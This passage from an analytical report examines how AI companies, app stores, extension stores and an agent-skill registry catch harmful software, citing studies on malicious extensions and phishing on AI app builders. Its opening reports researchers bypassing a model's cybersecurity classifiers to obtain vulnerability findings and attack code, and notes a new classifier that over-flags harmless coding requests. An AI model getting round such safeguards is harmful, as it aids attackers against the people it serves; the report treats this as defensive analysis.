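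The cybersecurity classifiers, by contrast, became stricter after researchers at Amazon bypassed them. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the bypass added little danger. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected people building ordinary apps.

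Users can object to a switch only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew after researchers and developers criticized it. Anthropic now lists some AI development tasks among those that cause a visible switch.

Rerouting also makes refusals harder to measure. On Anthropic's API, which lets other software use its models, a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up a replacement model. An experiment that uses the API may therefore record a refusal where someone using the Claude app would have got an answer from Opus 4.8. This may partly explain why Fable 5 refused every run in Kassianik and colleagues' hacking test. A complete test would report how often each model answered and whether the answers worked.

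### The figures an outsider would need

Apple discloses more about its checks than Google Play does, and both give a better idea of scale than the AI companies do. The AI companies say more about how particular people got around their safeguards. Legal pressure explains part of the difference, since Apple started its transparency report because of a settlement. European law also requires Anthropic to report some information, as its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows, but the threat reports are voluntary.

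| Figure needed | App stores | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items checked | Apple gives submissions; Google Play does not | No totals for software requests |
| Number blocked, by type of harm | Apple gives broad categories; Google Play gives one main total | Anthropic gives the share of sessions switched at Fable 5's launch, for all topics together |
| Harmful items that passed and came to light later | Apple counts bait-and-switch removals | Selected cases |
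| Time until discovery | Not given | Given for a few cases |
| Harmless items blocked by mistake | Successful appeals only | Successful appeals and occasional hints |
| Harmful items in a random sample that passed | Not given | Not given |

The last row would help most, because the other figures depend on what the company happened to notice. A store could choose 3,000 approved apps at random, have specialists examine them for much longer than a normal review, and publish the result. If the specialists found nothing harmful, the true share of harmful apps would probably be below 0.1%. The App Store has about 2.2 million apps, so up to 2,200 could still be harmful, plus any that the specialists would miss. That range is much narrower than any estimate based on the number of rejections.

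An AI company could do the same with conversations that its classifiers allowed. Anthropic already keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes and logs every time a person looks at it. Reviewers would have to follow strict privacy rules and look at whole projects rather than single requests.

AI companies and app stores could also work together to measure directly how often a store catches harmful software that got past an AI company's checks. When Anthropic bans someone for building a harmful app, Apple and Google could check whether they had approved it, as they presumably did with the dating apps. A few hundred cases would show the rate, though only for people whom Anthropic eventually caught.

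## How App Store review coped with the surge in AI-built apps

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by almost half between 2016 and 2024, then rose steeply as AI coding tools spread. By autumn 2026, Apple was reviewing about twice as many submissions a week as in 2025. This increase is a rare chance to see what happens to a publication check when its workload doubles.

### Counting the new apps

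Most of these figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm. The number of new apps per year fell from a record 890,000 in 2016 to about 420,000 in 2022, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. In 2025 it rose 30% to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Particle.news' *App Store Submissions Jump 84%*. The total for the first half was about 560,000, so the second quarter must have added roughly 324,000.

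These are counts of apps that appeared in the store, although many reports call them submissions. The difference is large because most submissions are updates and many are repeat attempts. In 2025, Apple reviewed about 15 submissions for every new app that Sensor Tower counted. The number of apps that appear can also rise without any increase in submissions, if Apple rejects a smaller share of them.

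MacStories' *App Store Chaos* cautions that Sensor Tower works from incomplete data. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* puts the 2025 total at 557,000, about 7% lower than Sensor Tower's figure. An error of that size would not change the overall conclusion.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, the report in The Information behind the 84% figure, names vibe coding tools as the likely cause. The main evidence is that the growth coincided with the release of coding agents such as Claude Code, as Sensor Tower analyst Abraham Yousef points out. But AppleInsider's *Vibe coding significantly boosted App Store review submissions in 2025* notes that the figures don't show how the extra apps were written.

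Download figures also support the AI explanation. According to TechSpot, App Store downloads grew only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026, so demand for apps can't explain the rise. The more likely cause is that apps became cheaper to make. Still, the 2016 record predates AI coding tools, so a large number of new apps doesn't by itself point to AI.

Professional developers also use AI tools, so the share of new apps that contain AI-written code is probably much larger than the share that would not exist without AI. If the number of new apps in the first half of 2026 would have been the same as in the first half of 2025 without AI, then AI accounts for about 280,000 of the 560,000 new apps. The number could be lower if something else contributed to the increase, or higher if AI had already raised the 2025 figure. Nobody appears to have checked a random sample of new apps to see how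 their developers made them.

### A day and a half or several weeks

Apple denies that reviews have become slower. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports the figures Apple gave The Information in April. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) has newer figures that Apple provided in October, along with complaints from game studios. Other developers describe their waits on Apple's forum, in threads such as *iOS app stuck in “Waiting for Review” for 11+ days*. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) gives tracked times, and Apple's *App Review* page makes a general promise.

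| Account | Reported wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's website | 90% take less than 24 hours | All submissions, no period given |
| Apple, April | 90% take up to 48 hours; average 1.5 days | Over 200,000 submissions a week for 12 weeks |
| Apple, October | Average 1.5 days; 14 hours for minor updates | 378,000 submissions a week for 12 weeks |
| Choicely | 6 to 15 hours in the queue, then 1 to 2 in review | Tracked submissions in 2026 |
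| The Next Web | 7 to 30 days or more in March | Unnamed developers, number not given |
| Game studios, October | Several weeks in some cases | A few anonymous small and mid-sized studios |
| Forum thread, August | 11 to 12 days | Two people waiting for their first approval |

The 30-day figure has the weakest support, because The Next Web doesn't say how many developers reported such waits. One participant in the forum thread quoted the figure to explain other people's delays, so repeated mentions of 30 days are not independent evidence.

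Developers who complain are also a biased sample, since someone whose app is approved overnight has little reason to post. The game studios' reports are more useful because they compare two stores. One studio reported that five of its apps had waited more than a week for Apple, while Google Play had approved all five within 24 hours. The apps were the same, so the difference must come from the stores, though Google may have checked them less carefully.

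Apple's averages could be correct even if some submissions waited much longer. If 98% of submissions took 1.1 days on average and the other 2% took three weeks, the overall average would be 1.5 days. At 378,000 submissions a week, that 2% would be more than 7,500.

New apps probably account for most of the long waits. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it reviews updates to existing apps first and that some new apps need extra scrutiny. A mid-sized studio with a game about five years old had noticed no change in how long its updates took. If minor updates made up 80% of submissions and took 14 hours, everything else would have to average more than five days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. Apple gave neither the share of minor updates nor an average for new apps.

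Apple promises on its website that 90% of reviews take less than 24 hours, but this is probably out of date. Reviews take 36 hours on average overall, so the promise could hold only if the slowest tenth took at least six days on average.

A long wait also doesn't mean a careful review. In another forum thread, *MacOS App Reviews taking a long time*, a developer described waiting 89 hours for a review that lasted four minutes.

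Together, the accounts suggest that Apple kept up with most of its work by letting some newcomers wait. The average review time stayed at 1.5 days between April and October, although weekly submissions rose by up to 89%. That is impressive if Apple counted submissions the same way both times.

### The rule against changing code

Apple also restricted some of the tools that people use to build apps. Guideline 2.5.2 of its review rules forbids apps from downloading or running code that changes what they or other apps do. Apple makes a limited exception for educational apps that let users see and edit all the code. Its developer licence also allows some downloaded code if it doesn't change the app's advertised purpose.

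The rule is awkward for AI app builders because their phone apps usually display newly generated software within the app so that users can try it. Apple has reviewed the builder's app but not the generated software.

In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reported that Apple was blocking updates to two app builders, Replit and Vibecode. A reply to Delgado-Chavez in *Apple's App Store Strict Enforcement of Replit submissions as of March 2026* (2026) points out that Apple did not block apps people had made with Replit. Apple wanted Replit to open generated apps in a separate browser. According to TBPN Digest's *Apple blocks vibe coding apps from App Store updates* (2026), Replit answered that it was only showing them in a web view, the built-in browser window many apps use.

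Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a "total lie" and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). On 15 May, Masad announced that the companies had settled their dispute, and Replit released its first iPhone update in four months. Neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update*.

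Apple's reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its updates if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. This condition is harder to defend on security grounds, because Apple would review any such app before it reached the store. Vibecode was reportedly close to approval in March, but neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

The third builder, Anything, fared worst. It entered the store in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. Its co-founder Dhruv Amin says people have used it to publish thousands of apps. Amin then submitted a version that showed previews in a web browser, much as Apple wanted Replit to do, but Apple blocked that version too and removed the app on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026).

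The vibe coding app Anything returned to the App Store on 3 April and was gone again by 6 April, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*. It was still out of the store later that month, when its developers said in 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps* that Apple had rejected four technical fixes. They had started letting customers order apps by text message and were working on a desktop program for previews, neither of which needs an iPhone app.

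Apple says it has no rule against vibe coding and that an app should not change after review. The developers of the app Anything accept the purpose of this second rule but deny that it applies to them, because they see it as a defence against malicious apps. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* adds the objection that if the rule is so old, Apple should have rejected these apps at the start.

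Apple's concern is reasonable, because the fake Ads Manager apps showed the harm software can do when it changes after approval. But in an app builder, the person who sees the new software is usually the one who asked for it. If that software is a fake bank page, the victims are the people who later receive the link, and the rule doesn't protect them. The maker can also build the same page on Replit's website. The rule protects iPhone owners from a harmful app builder more than it protects the public from what people make with one.

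Apple also has commercial reasons to enforce it. The builders compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, and software that runs on the web avoids the store's commission of 15% to 30%. These motives are a reason to ask for a clearer explanation than Apple gave in the Replit settlement, though they don't make the security argument wrong.

The restrictions had no visible effect on the number of new apps. More appeared in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, even though Anything was out of the store for nearly all of that quarter and Replit could not update its app until mid-May. Apple had targeted only a few phone apps, and most popular coding tools run on computers.

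### Whether more harmful apps got through

No published measurement shows whether App Store review missed a larger share of problem apps as submissions increased. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malware through.

Reports of scam apps that passed review don't settle whether review got worse, either. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, links to seven such reports, five of them from 2026. But recent scams are easier to recall, and when criminals submit more scam apps, more will get through even if review is as good as before.

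Reviewers may now have too little time for each app. At ten minutes per submission, Apple would have needed about 730 full-time reviewers for its average week in 2025, and about 1,575 for 378,000 submissions a week. Unless the staff has grown that much, reviewers must now spend less time on each submission or leave more of the work to software.

Apple could use its own records to test whether busy periods affected its reviews. It could compare the share of apps it removed for fraud within six months among those approved in its busiest weeks and those approved in quiet ones. Criminals might submit more apps in busy weeks, which would distort the comparison. Specialists could avoid that problem by auditing random samples of rejected and approved apps from both periods, without knowing which weeks the apps came from.

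### Reviewing with AI

Apple said in April that a person has to review every submission and that AI tools increasingly assist with the review. In October it said it had expanded automation, strengthened its detection of abuse and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing it.

Apple has also tried to reduce the number of submissions. In June it tightened a rule against apps that are indistinguishable from those already available, as 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* reports. Developers who repeatedly submit certain low-effort apps can lose their accounts. The rule is mainly about quality, but it might catch some scams, since criminals often disguise them as unoriginal apps, such as collections of quotes.

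AI could save reviewers a great deal of time. The small model that Steinberg and Gal tested as a code reviewer falsely flagged 4.6% of harmless changes. At that rate, a tool screening 378,000 mostly harmless submissions a week would wrongly flag about 17,000. If each took ten minutes to check, about 72 people could review them, plus a few more for the harmful submissions.

However, anything the tool wrongly cleared would go straight into the store. Steinberg and Gal's reviewer missed some planted security holes even though it could read the source code, which Apple doesn't normally receive. AI also doesn't solve the problem of apps that change after approval.

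Automated review may already be making mistakes. One small studio told Mobilegamer.biz about seemingly automated rejections that were based on wrong conclusions and took no account of the test accounts and notes it had supplied. But a developer can't easily tell whether software or a hurried reviewer made the mistake, and a few complaints aren't enough to estimate how often automated review wrongly rejects apps.

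Friedman would rather have reviewers spend less time on routine updates from developers with a long record of approved apps, and more on likely scams. Since most submissions are updates, this could free more time than any change to the review of new apps. But trusted accounts would become worth buying or stealing, because whoever controlled one could send harmful code to existing users with little scrutiny. Apple could limit that risk by fully reviewing a random share of these updates, along with every update that follows a change of owner or asks for new permissions.

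## How long malicious extensions stay in stores

Apple and Google publish yearly totals of the phone apps they remove, but not how long the harmful ones stayed in their stores. Better data exist for browser extensions. In 2015, Google measured how long malicious extensions stayed in its store, and three later studies measured this from outside the company. The results range from 25 minutes to a year and a half.

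### A public record of removals

A browser extension, such as an ad blocker or a grammar checker, can have access that an ordinary website doesn't. Depending on the permissions it declares, it can read the browsing history, change what a page displays, intercept network traffic and download files. A thief who persuades a bank's customers to install a malicious extension can use it to read what they type on the bank's real website, without building a fake one.

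Google doesn't keep an archive of deleted extensions. ChromeStats, an independent service, has copied the Chrome Web Store once a day since July 2020, including each extension's code, number of users and date of last update. Google also publishes a reason for some removals, such as malware or a policy violation. An outsider can use the daily copies and the published reasons to calculate how long a malicious extension was available.

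Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass found in *Two Heads are Better Than One* (2026) that about 72% of removals from the Chrome store had no published reason, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the company or the developer took those extensions down. The Edge and Firefox stores publish no reasons. Malware that Google never recognized has no label in any archive.

### 25 minutes and 380 days

The shortest time comes from Google's own researchers. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all those submitted, and removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Google's detection system, WebEval, caught a reported 96.5% of malware. That rate presumably covers only malware that Google eventually identified, so the true rate could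 be lower.

Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million Chrome users. That is an average of more than 500,000 users per extension.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used the ChromeStats archive and got a very different answer. They studied 10,426 extensions that Google removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One, TeleApp, lasted 3,105 days, or eight and a half years. The extensions had 280 million users in total when Google removed them, counting a person once for each extension they had. Users didn't seem to notice anything wrong, since the median rating of the extensions that had ratings was almost five out of five stars.

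Both figures can be true, mainly because the two studies looked at different sets of extensions. Google's researchers could see every submission, including those that Google removed almost immediately. ChromeStats visits the store once a day, so an extension that is online for 25 minutes has less than a 2% chance of being there during a visit.

Suppose criminals submit 1,000 malicious extensions. Google removes 600 within 25 minutes and 300 more before the archive's next visit, and the last 100 stay for 380 days on average. Google could report that it removed more than half within 25 minutes and the archive could show an average of 380 days, and both would be accurate, because the archive records only the last 100. The average for all 1,000 is about 38 days, nearly all of it due to those 100.

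The studies also used different kinds of average. A few extensions that last for years raise a mean a lot but hardly affect a median. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) ran their own daily crawler from March 2020 to March 2024 and found that malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days.

| Study | Malware covered | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
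| Jagpal and colleagues | All that Google detected in three years | Creation to removal | Median of 25 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues | Removed 2020–2023 and in the archive | Last update to removal | Mean of 380 days |
| Moreno and colleagues | Found by a daily crawler, 2020–2024 | Release of the offending version to removal | Median of 282 days |

The typical malicious extension in the later data lasted more than nine months, so a few extreme cases can't explain most of the gap. Of the extensions that Google took down for any violation, it removed only 4% within a week and 13% within a month.

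The studies also cover different periods, and Google's review may have changed between them. About 4,760 of the malicious extensions in the 2015 study stayed in the store for more than 25 minutes. The archive contains more than twice as many from a slightly shorter period, which could mean that more malware was getting into the store by 2020. But one developer was responsible for 1,041 extensions that Google removed as malware, and Google may also have broadened its definition of malware.

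### Why 380 days is a minimum

Hsu and colleagues started counting at the last update because they couldn't tell when each extension became malicious. Suppose a developer publishes spyware in January 2020 and changes its icon in December 2021, and the store removes it in January 2022. The spyware was available for two years, but they would count only one month. The true average time in the store is therefore at least 380 days for these extensions, and probably longer.

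The sample also leaves out malware that was still in the store in May 2023. Extensions that are good at avoiding detection are more likely to be missing, so this too probably makes the average too low.

The 380-day figure is a minimum for how long the extensions were available, but they may have done damage for less time. A developer's server could have switched on the harmful behaviour some time after the last update.

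Well-meant extensions with security flaws lasted much longer. Hsu and colleagues followed 184 extensions that other researchers had found to be vulnerable. The vulnerable versions had been in the store for 1,248 days on average, and half were still there and vulnerable two years after the researchers disclosed the flaws. Extensions with no known problem stayed for 1,152 days on average, so a known flaw didn't shorten an extension's time in the store. As far as Hsu and colleagues know, Google's review can't detect such flaws.

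### Copies of extensions that Google had already removed

Some of the delay looks avoidable, because Google had seen much of this software before. Moreno and colleagues collected 366,617 extensions and built a tool that groups extensions with similar declared permissions and similar use of browser functions. They then looked at groups in which Google had taken down at least one extension.

These groups contained 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72% of them and developers had withdrawn 11%, but the other 17,021 were still available in March 2024, with a combined 172 million users. About 86% of the extensions in these groups appeared after Google had first removed a very similar one.

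The 17,021 extensions are only suspected malware. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, the tool was right 85.4% of the time when it labelled a pair similar, and it missed a fifth of the similar pairs. An extension that resembles malware may also be legitimate. For example, thieves copy genuine cryptocurrency wallets, so the originals resemble malware. Most of the largest groups consisted of extensions that put a new wallpaper on each new tab, and many of these extensions broke a rule against repetitive content that Google introduced only in 2021.

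Still, there is direct evidence that Google wasn't looking for copies. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical main scripts. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. If Google had searched for that script after the first removal, it could have reviewed all nine in January.

Google could also have paid more attention to the publishers. Moreno and colleagues found 6,156 publishers that had lost several extensions to takedowns, and 663 of these still had at least one suspect extension in the store. Google's policy is to suspend accounts after repeated violations. Checking these accounts and searching for copies would take little effort. A match should only prompt a closer look, though, because one group of 1,397 extensions shared a script so generic that the developers had probably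 all copied it from a tutorial or forum.

### Removed from Chrome, available on Edge

Microsoft's Edge browser can run nearly the same extensions as Chrome but has its own store. Chaudhry and colleagues asked whether Microsoft acts when Google removes an extension as malware. They started with 6,000 pairs of extensions that ChromeStats had matched across the two stores by name, developer and description. They compared the code of Edge extensions with versions that Google had removed as malware, then inspected the closest matches by hand.

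This confirmed 13 malicious extensions on Edge. Eleven were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions. They had almost 134,000 users. One was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it copied the user's Facebook cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in, and sent them to an outside server. Its developer updated it twice on Edge shortly after Google removed the Chrome version.

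Eleven extensions are a small sample, and they are the ones Microsoft hadn't removed, so 551 days isn't the typical delay. Of 63 Edge extensions whose Chrome versions Google had removed as malware, 26 had also disappeared from Edge. But the study could only find extensions with similar details in both stores, and malicious developers change their names more often than others do, so it probably missed some malicious extensions.

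After the study, on 16 December 2025, the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day, so its reviewers could evidently recognize the malware once someone pointed it out. Google's decisions had been public for more than a year by then, and regular comparison with the Chrome store would have revealed the malware much earlier.

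However, Google's decisions are not a perfect guide to which extensions are malicious. For seven of the closest matches, the researchers couldn't find clear malicious behaviour even in the Chrome version. They also found 104 extensions that had returned to the Chrome store after a removal, all of which Google had labelled as malware at some point. Some of these may have come back in a clean version, but for 21 of them Google changed its stated reason for the removal even though it had removed the extension only once. These inconsistencies affect every study that relies on Google's labels.

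### Why automatic detectors fall behind

A store could try to find malware faster by training a machine-learning system on extensions it has already removed. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues did this in *It’s not Easy* (2025), using 7,140 malicious extensions and 63,598 that they assumed to be harmless. One of their detectors used the code, another used other details such as permissions and descriptions, and a third used both. In the first test, each classified about 98% of extensions correctly.

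That test mixed extensions from different years, so the training data probably included close relatives of the malware used in the test. When the researchers removed all 2023 malware from the training data, the detectors missed 54% to 79% of the 2023 malware, but still only 4% to 6% of the older malware.

The reason is concept drift, which means that what a detector has to recognize changes after its training. Words like "wallpaper" in an extension's summary were among the strongest clues for several years, because criminals often disguised malicious extensions as wallpaper extensions. A detector that relies on such clues fails when criminals choose another disguise. Technical changes can also make a detector fail. When Google introduced a new format for extensions, the combined detector caught only 9 of the 58 malicious extensions that used it in 2021.

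False alarms were a problem too. When the researchers ran the detectors on 35,462 extensions from 2023, all three flagged the same 1,131 as malicious. Google had already removed 28 of these as malware by the time the researchers began checking them. The researchers examined 200 of the others by hand and confirmed 40 as malicious. The 200 weren't a random sample, but most of the alarms seem to have been false. In the first test, less than 2% of the alarms raised by all three detectors were false.

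Commercial scanners did even worse. The researchers sent the 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, which checks files with more than 70 antivirus products. It missed 97.6% of them when two products had to agree for a detection to count. These products look mainly for other kinds of malware, so a clean result is weak evidence that an extension is safe.

The combined detector made fewer mistakes when the researchers regularly retrained it, adding 15 new examples a month from those it had classified with the least confidence. But the researchers already knew which extensions were malicious, and a store often wouldn't. If reviewers take nine months to recognize a typical malicious extension, much of the newest malware will be labeled harmless in the training data. The study also tested only fairly simple detectors. Language models that read the code, as Steinberg and Gal's reviewer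 did, might detect unfamiliar malware better.

### Years of good conduct

Some extensions turn malicious only after becoming popular. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* describes five that were harmless for years until updates in mid-2024 turned them into spyware. Some had "Featured" or "Verified" status in the Chrome and Edge stores. The most widespread, WeTab, had about three million installations on Edge and reported the pages its users visited.

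The developers in these cases sent new code through the stores, so the reviewers had a chance to catch it. The fake Ads Manager apps, by contrast, changed without an update. Extensions normally update themselves, so users had no reason to check them again, and the badges they saw had been granted before the code changed.

The sleeper extensions also show the danger in Friedman's proposal to review trusted developers' updates less closely. A good record makes an attack less likely, but it also attracts users, and having more users makes an attack more worthwhile. A store could take both into account by reviewing updates more closely as an extension gains users, whatever its record.

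Extensions that turn malicious after publication complicate the measurement of time in store. If an extension was harmless from 2018 to 2024, counting from its first publication adds those six years to the total. Counting from the last update avoids this error but gives too short a time if the developer has updated the extension since adding the spyware. Moreno and colleagues counted from the release of the version that broke the rules, which is the best choice in principle but requires knowing which version that was.

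### Copies that keep running

Moreno and colleagues explain that, since version 117, Chrome has used Google's removal labels to decide which installed extensions to disable. A mistaken label can therefore leave spyware running.

Google labelled similar extensions inconsistently. In one group of about 1,800 almost identical wallpaper extensions, it labelled 255 as malware, 698 as policy violations and 735 as minor violations. Some users would have had their extension disabled as malware, while others with nearly the same one would have received only a warning.

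Google can also label an extension as malware months after it leaves the store. Chaudhry and colleagues traced an extension for viewing the Chinese video site Youku. It left the Chrome store for the last time in July 2024 with no stated reason, and Google changed the reason to malware in March 2025. If Chrome waited for that label before disabling the extension, installed copies could have run for another eight months. None of the time-in-store figures include such periods.

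### A registry that began with few checks

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. People extend it with "skills" from a public registry, ClawHub. A skill is mainly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with program files, and it can use whatever access the agent has to the owner's computer. ClawHub at first had no automated scanning, according to *SoK*, a 2026 survey of agent skills.

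In early February 2026, VirusTotal (2026) reported analysing 314 skills from a single user who consistently published malware. That month, OpenClaw began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports. The registry automatically approves skills that the scan finds harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily.

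Before this change, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in an early audit, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues. The paper also gives the registry's own figures for 31 May 2026, after the change.

| | Koi Security's early audit | Registry's verdicts, 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 2,857 | 67,453 |
| Malicious | 341 (12%) | 206 (0.3%) |
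| Suspicious | Not given | 25,504 (38%) |

The malicious share fell by a factor of about 40, but it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to scanning. The first figure comes from an outside audit and the second from the registry's automated system, which may use a narrower definition of malicious and can't count what it misses. The registry also grew more than twentyfold, so new legitimate skills would have reduced the share even if no malicious ones had been removed.

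Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five malicious skills that the scans had missed and that users could still download. Another company had publicly described one of them in March, and it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its count doesn't show how often the scans miss malicious skills.

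In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two experienced annotators decided which of 180 skills deserved human review, without seeing the results from the registry's three scanners. Each scanner missed between 39% and 78% of the skills they picked. But a skill could deserve review without being malicious. The percentages also may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive.

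The scanners seldom agree, partly because they check for different things. Koc and colleagues report that 82% of the skills flagged by any of the three scanners were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 14 of the malicious skills but three quarters of the suspicious ones. A registry that relied on either scanner alone would miss most of what the other finds.

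Using more scanners produces more warnings, though. SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it analysed, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). If 0.3% of skills are malicious, fewer than one in 100 of those warnings would be about a malicious skill, even if SkillSpector caught all the malicious ones. Many of the other warnings may point to real risks, but users who see warnings on almost half of skills will probably learn to ignore them.

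### How much of this applies to AI-written software

None of the four extension studies separates AI-written software from the rest. The 2015 study predates AI coding tools, and the data behind the 380-day and 282-day figures end in 2023 and early 2024, so people probably wrote most of that code. The figures apply to AI-written extensions only where the store's practices delayed removal.

Several of the delays came from the stores' own habits. Microsoft left malware on Edge that Google had already identified, and Google didn't search for copies of extensions it had removed. Both habits would matter just as much if a model had written the code.

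However, searching for copies may become less effective because criminals can have a model vary the code, as the studio behind the fake dating apps did. Concept drift could also speed up if AI makes new disguises easier to create.

Stores may also have more extensions to check. The Chrome store had 124,094 extensions in February 2023 according to Hsu and colleagues, and nearly 200,000 in December 2025 according to Chaudhry and colleagues. Part of this increase may come from different ways of counting, since Rosenzweig and colleagues already found 168,953 in November 2023. These counts don't show how many of the newer extensions AI wrote.

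The finding about vulnerable extensions probably applies best to AI-written ones. VirusTotal says careless skills, which people generate quickly and publish without much thought for security, are increasingly common in the era of vibe coding. Someone who has never read an extension's code may not know how to respond when a researcher reports a flaw in it. Even before AI tools were common, 60% of Chrome extensions had never received an update. If stores treat AI-written extensions as they have treated others, flaws could remain for years even if no one tries to hide them.

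## Companies that both generate and host apps

AI app builders such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt and v0 (owned by the web host Vercel) each have the user's request, the code, the account and the live site. This gives them far more information than an extension store, which receives finished code from someone it knows little about.

When one company both generates and hosts an app, no outside reviewer checks the app before the public can see it. Unit 42 describes a popular AI website builder that can publish a site within seconds without verifying an email address or phone number. If such a company's own checks miss a fake bank page, one of the bank's customers may be the first outsider to see it.

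### Counting the harmful sites

Several security companies have counted harmful pages on these services. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* covers links in emails, and Trend Micro tracked one kind of page that such emails lead to. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) reports how many sites the antivirus company Gen Digital blocked for its customers. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* gives monthly figures for two unnamed platforms. *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login pages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the newest count, by the security company Aikido, which searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and small apps.

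| Source | Period | Items counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | From February 2025 | Harmful Lovable links in emails | Tens of thousands a month |
| Trend Micro | From January 2025 | Sites with a fake captcha | 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable, 3 on Netlify |
| Rubín and colleagues | January to August 2025 | Harmful "AI-generated" sites blocked | About 140,000 |
| Netcraft, first platform | January to October 2025 | Reports a month | From under 250 to over 4,000 |
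| Netcraft, second platform | Year to March 2026 | Attacks a month | From about 10 to over 1,500 |
| Ahmed, on Aikido's search | November 2026 | Phishing pages on Hugging Face | 42, including 29 built with its DeepSite tool |

All of these companies sell security products, so they benefit if the problem looks large. They also counted different things. Many links can lead to one site, so Proofpoint's tens of thousands of Lovable links don't contradict Trend Micro's 43 Lovable sites.

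Gen Digital's total is the largest and probably the least precise. Rubín and colleagues investigated 40 builders, but they don't explain how they established that AI had made a site. Several of their examples were on Webflow and Squarespace, where people built sites by hand long before those services offered AI tools. Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight* points out that anyone with an account can use a Vercel address, so having one doesn't prove that AI wrote a page either.

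Counts can also differ widely between versions of the same announcement. In August 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 390,000 phishing attacks in 12 months through Vercel, Netlify and three similar services. Another version, in Hiru News' *Popular cloud platforms used in over 200,000 phishing attacks*, gave 209,000.

None of these sources gives the total number of sites on each service. Reports about the first platform Netcraft describes rose at least sixteenfold in nine months, but if the platform grew as fast, the share of harmful sites didn't change. Lovable reportedly added 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, or about three million a month. On a service of that size, 4,000 phishing pages a month would be one in 750 new projects.

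AI app builders also account for only a small part of all phishing. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) lists 1.45 million attacks between May and July 2026. About 7% used a service that gives customers addresses under its own domain, as AI app builders usually do. The share fell from 9% in the previous three months because other phishing grew faster. Udinmwen's *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (2026) cites Netcraft data showing that about one in eight phishing addresses targeting US financial companies in the first half of 2026 was on free hosting. Both shares include hosts without AI tools, but they leave out criminals who pay to use their own domain on an AI app builder.

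### A puzzle in front of the fake page

Some of the harmful Lovable pages contained no fake login form. Proofpoint describes a February 2025 campaign that sent hundreds of thousands of emails and affected more than 5,000 organizations. The emails linked to a Lovable page with a captcha, a puzzle meant to check that a visitor is human. Solving it led to a counterfeit Microsoft login page, which ran on a phishing kit called Tycoon.

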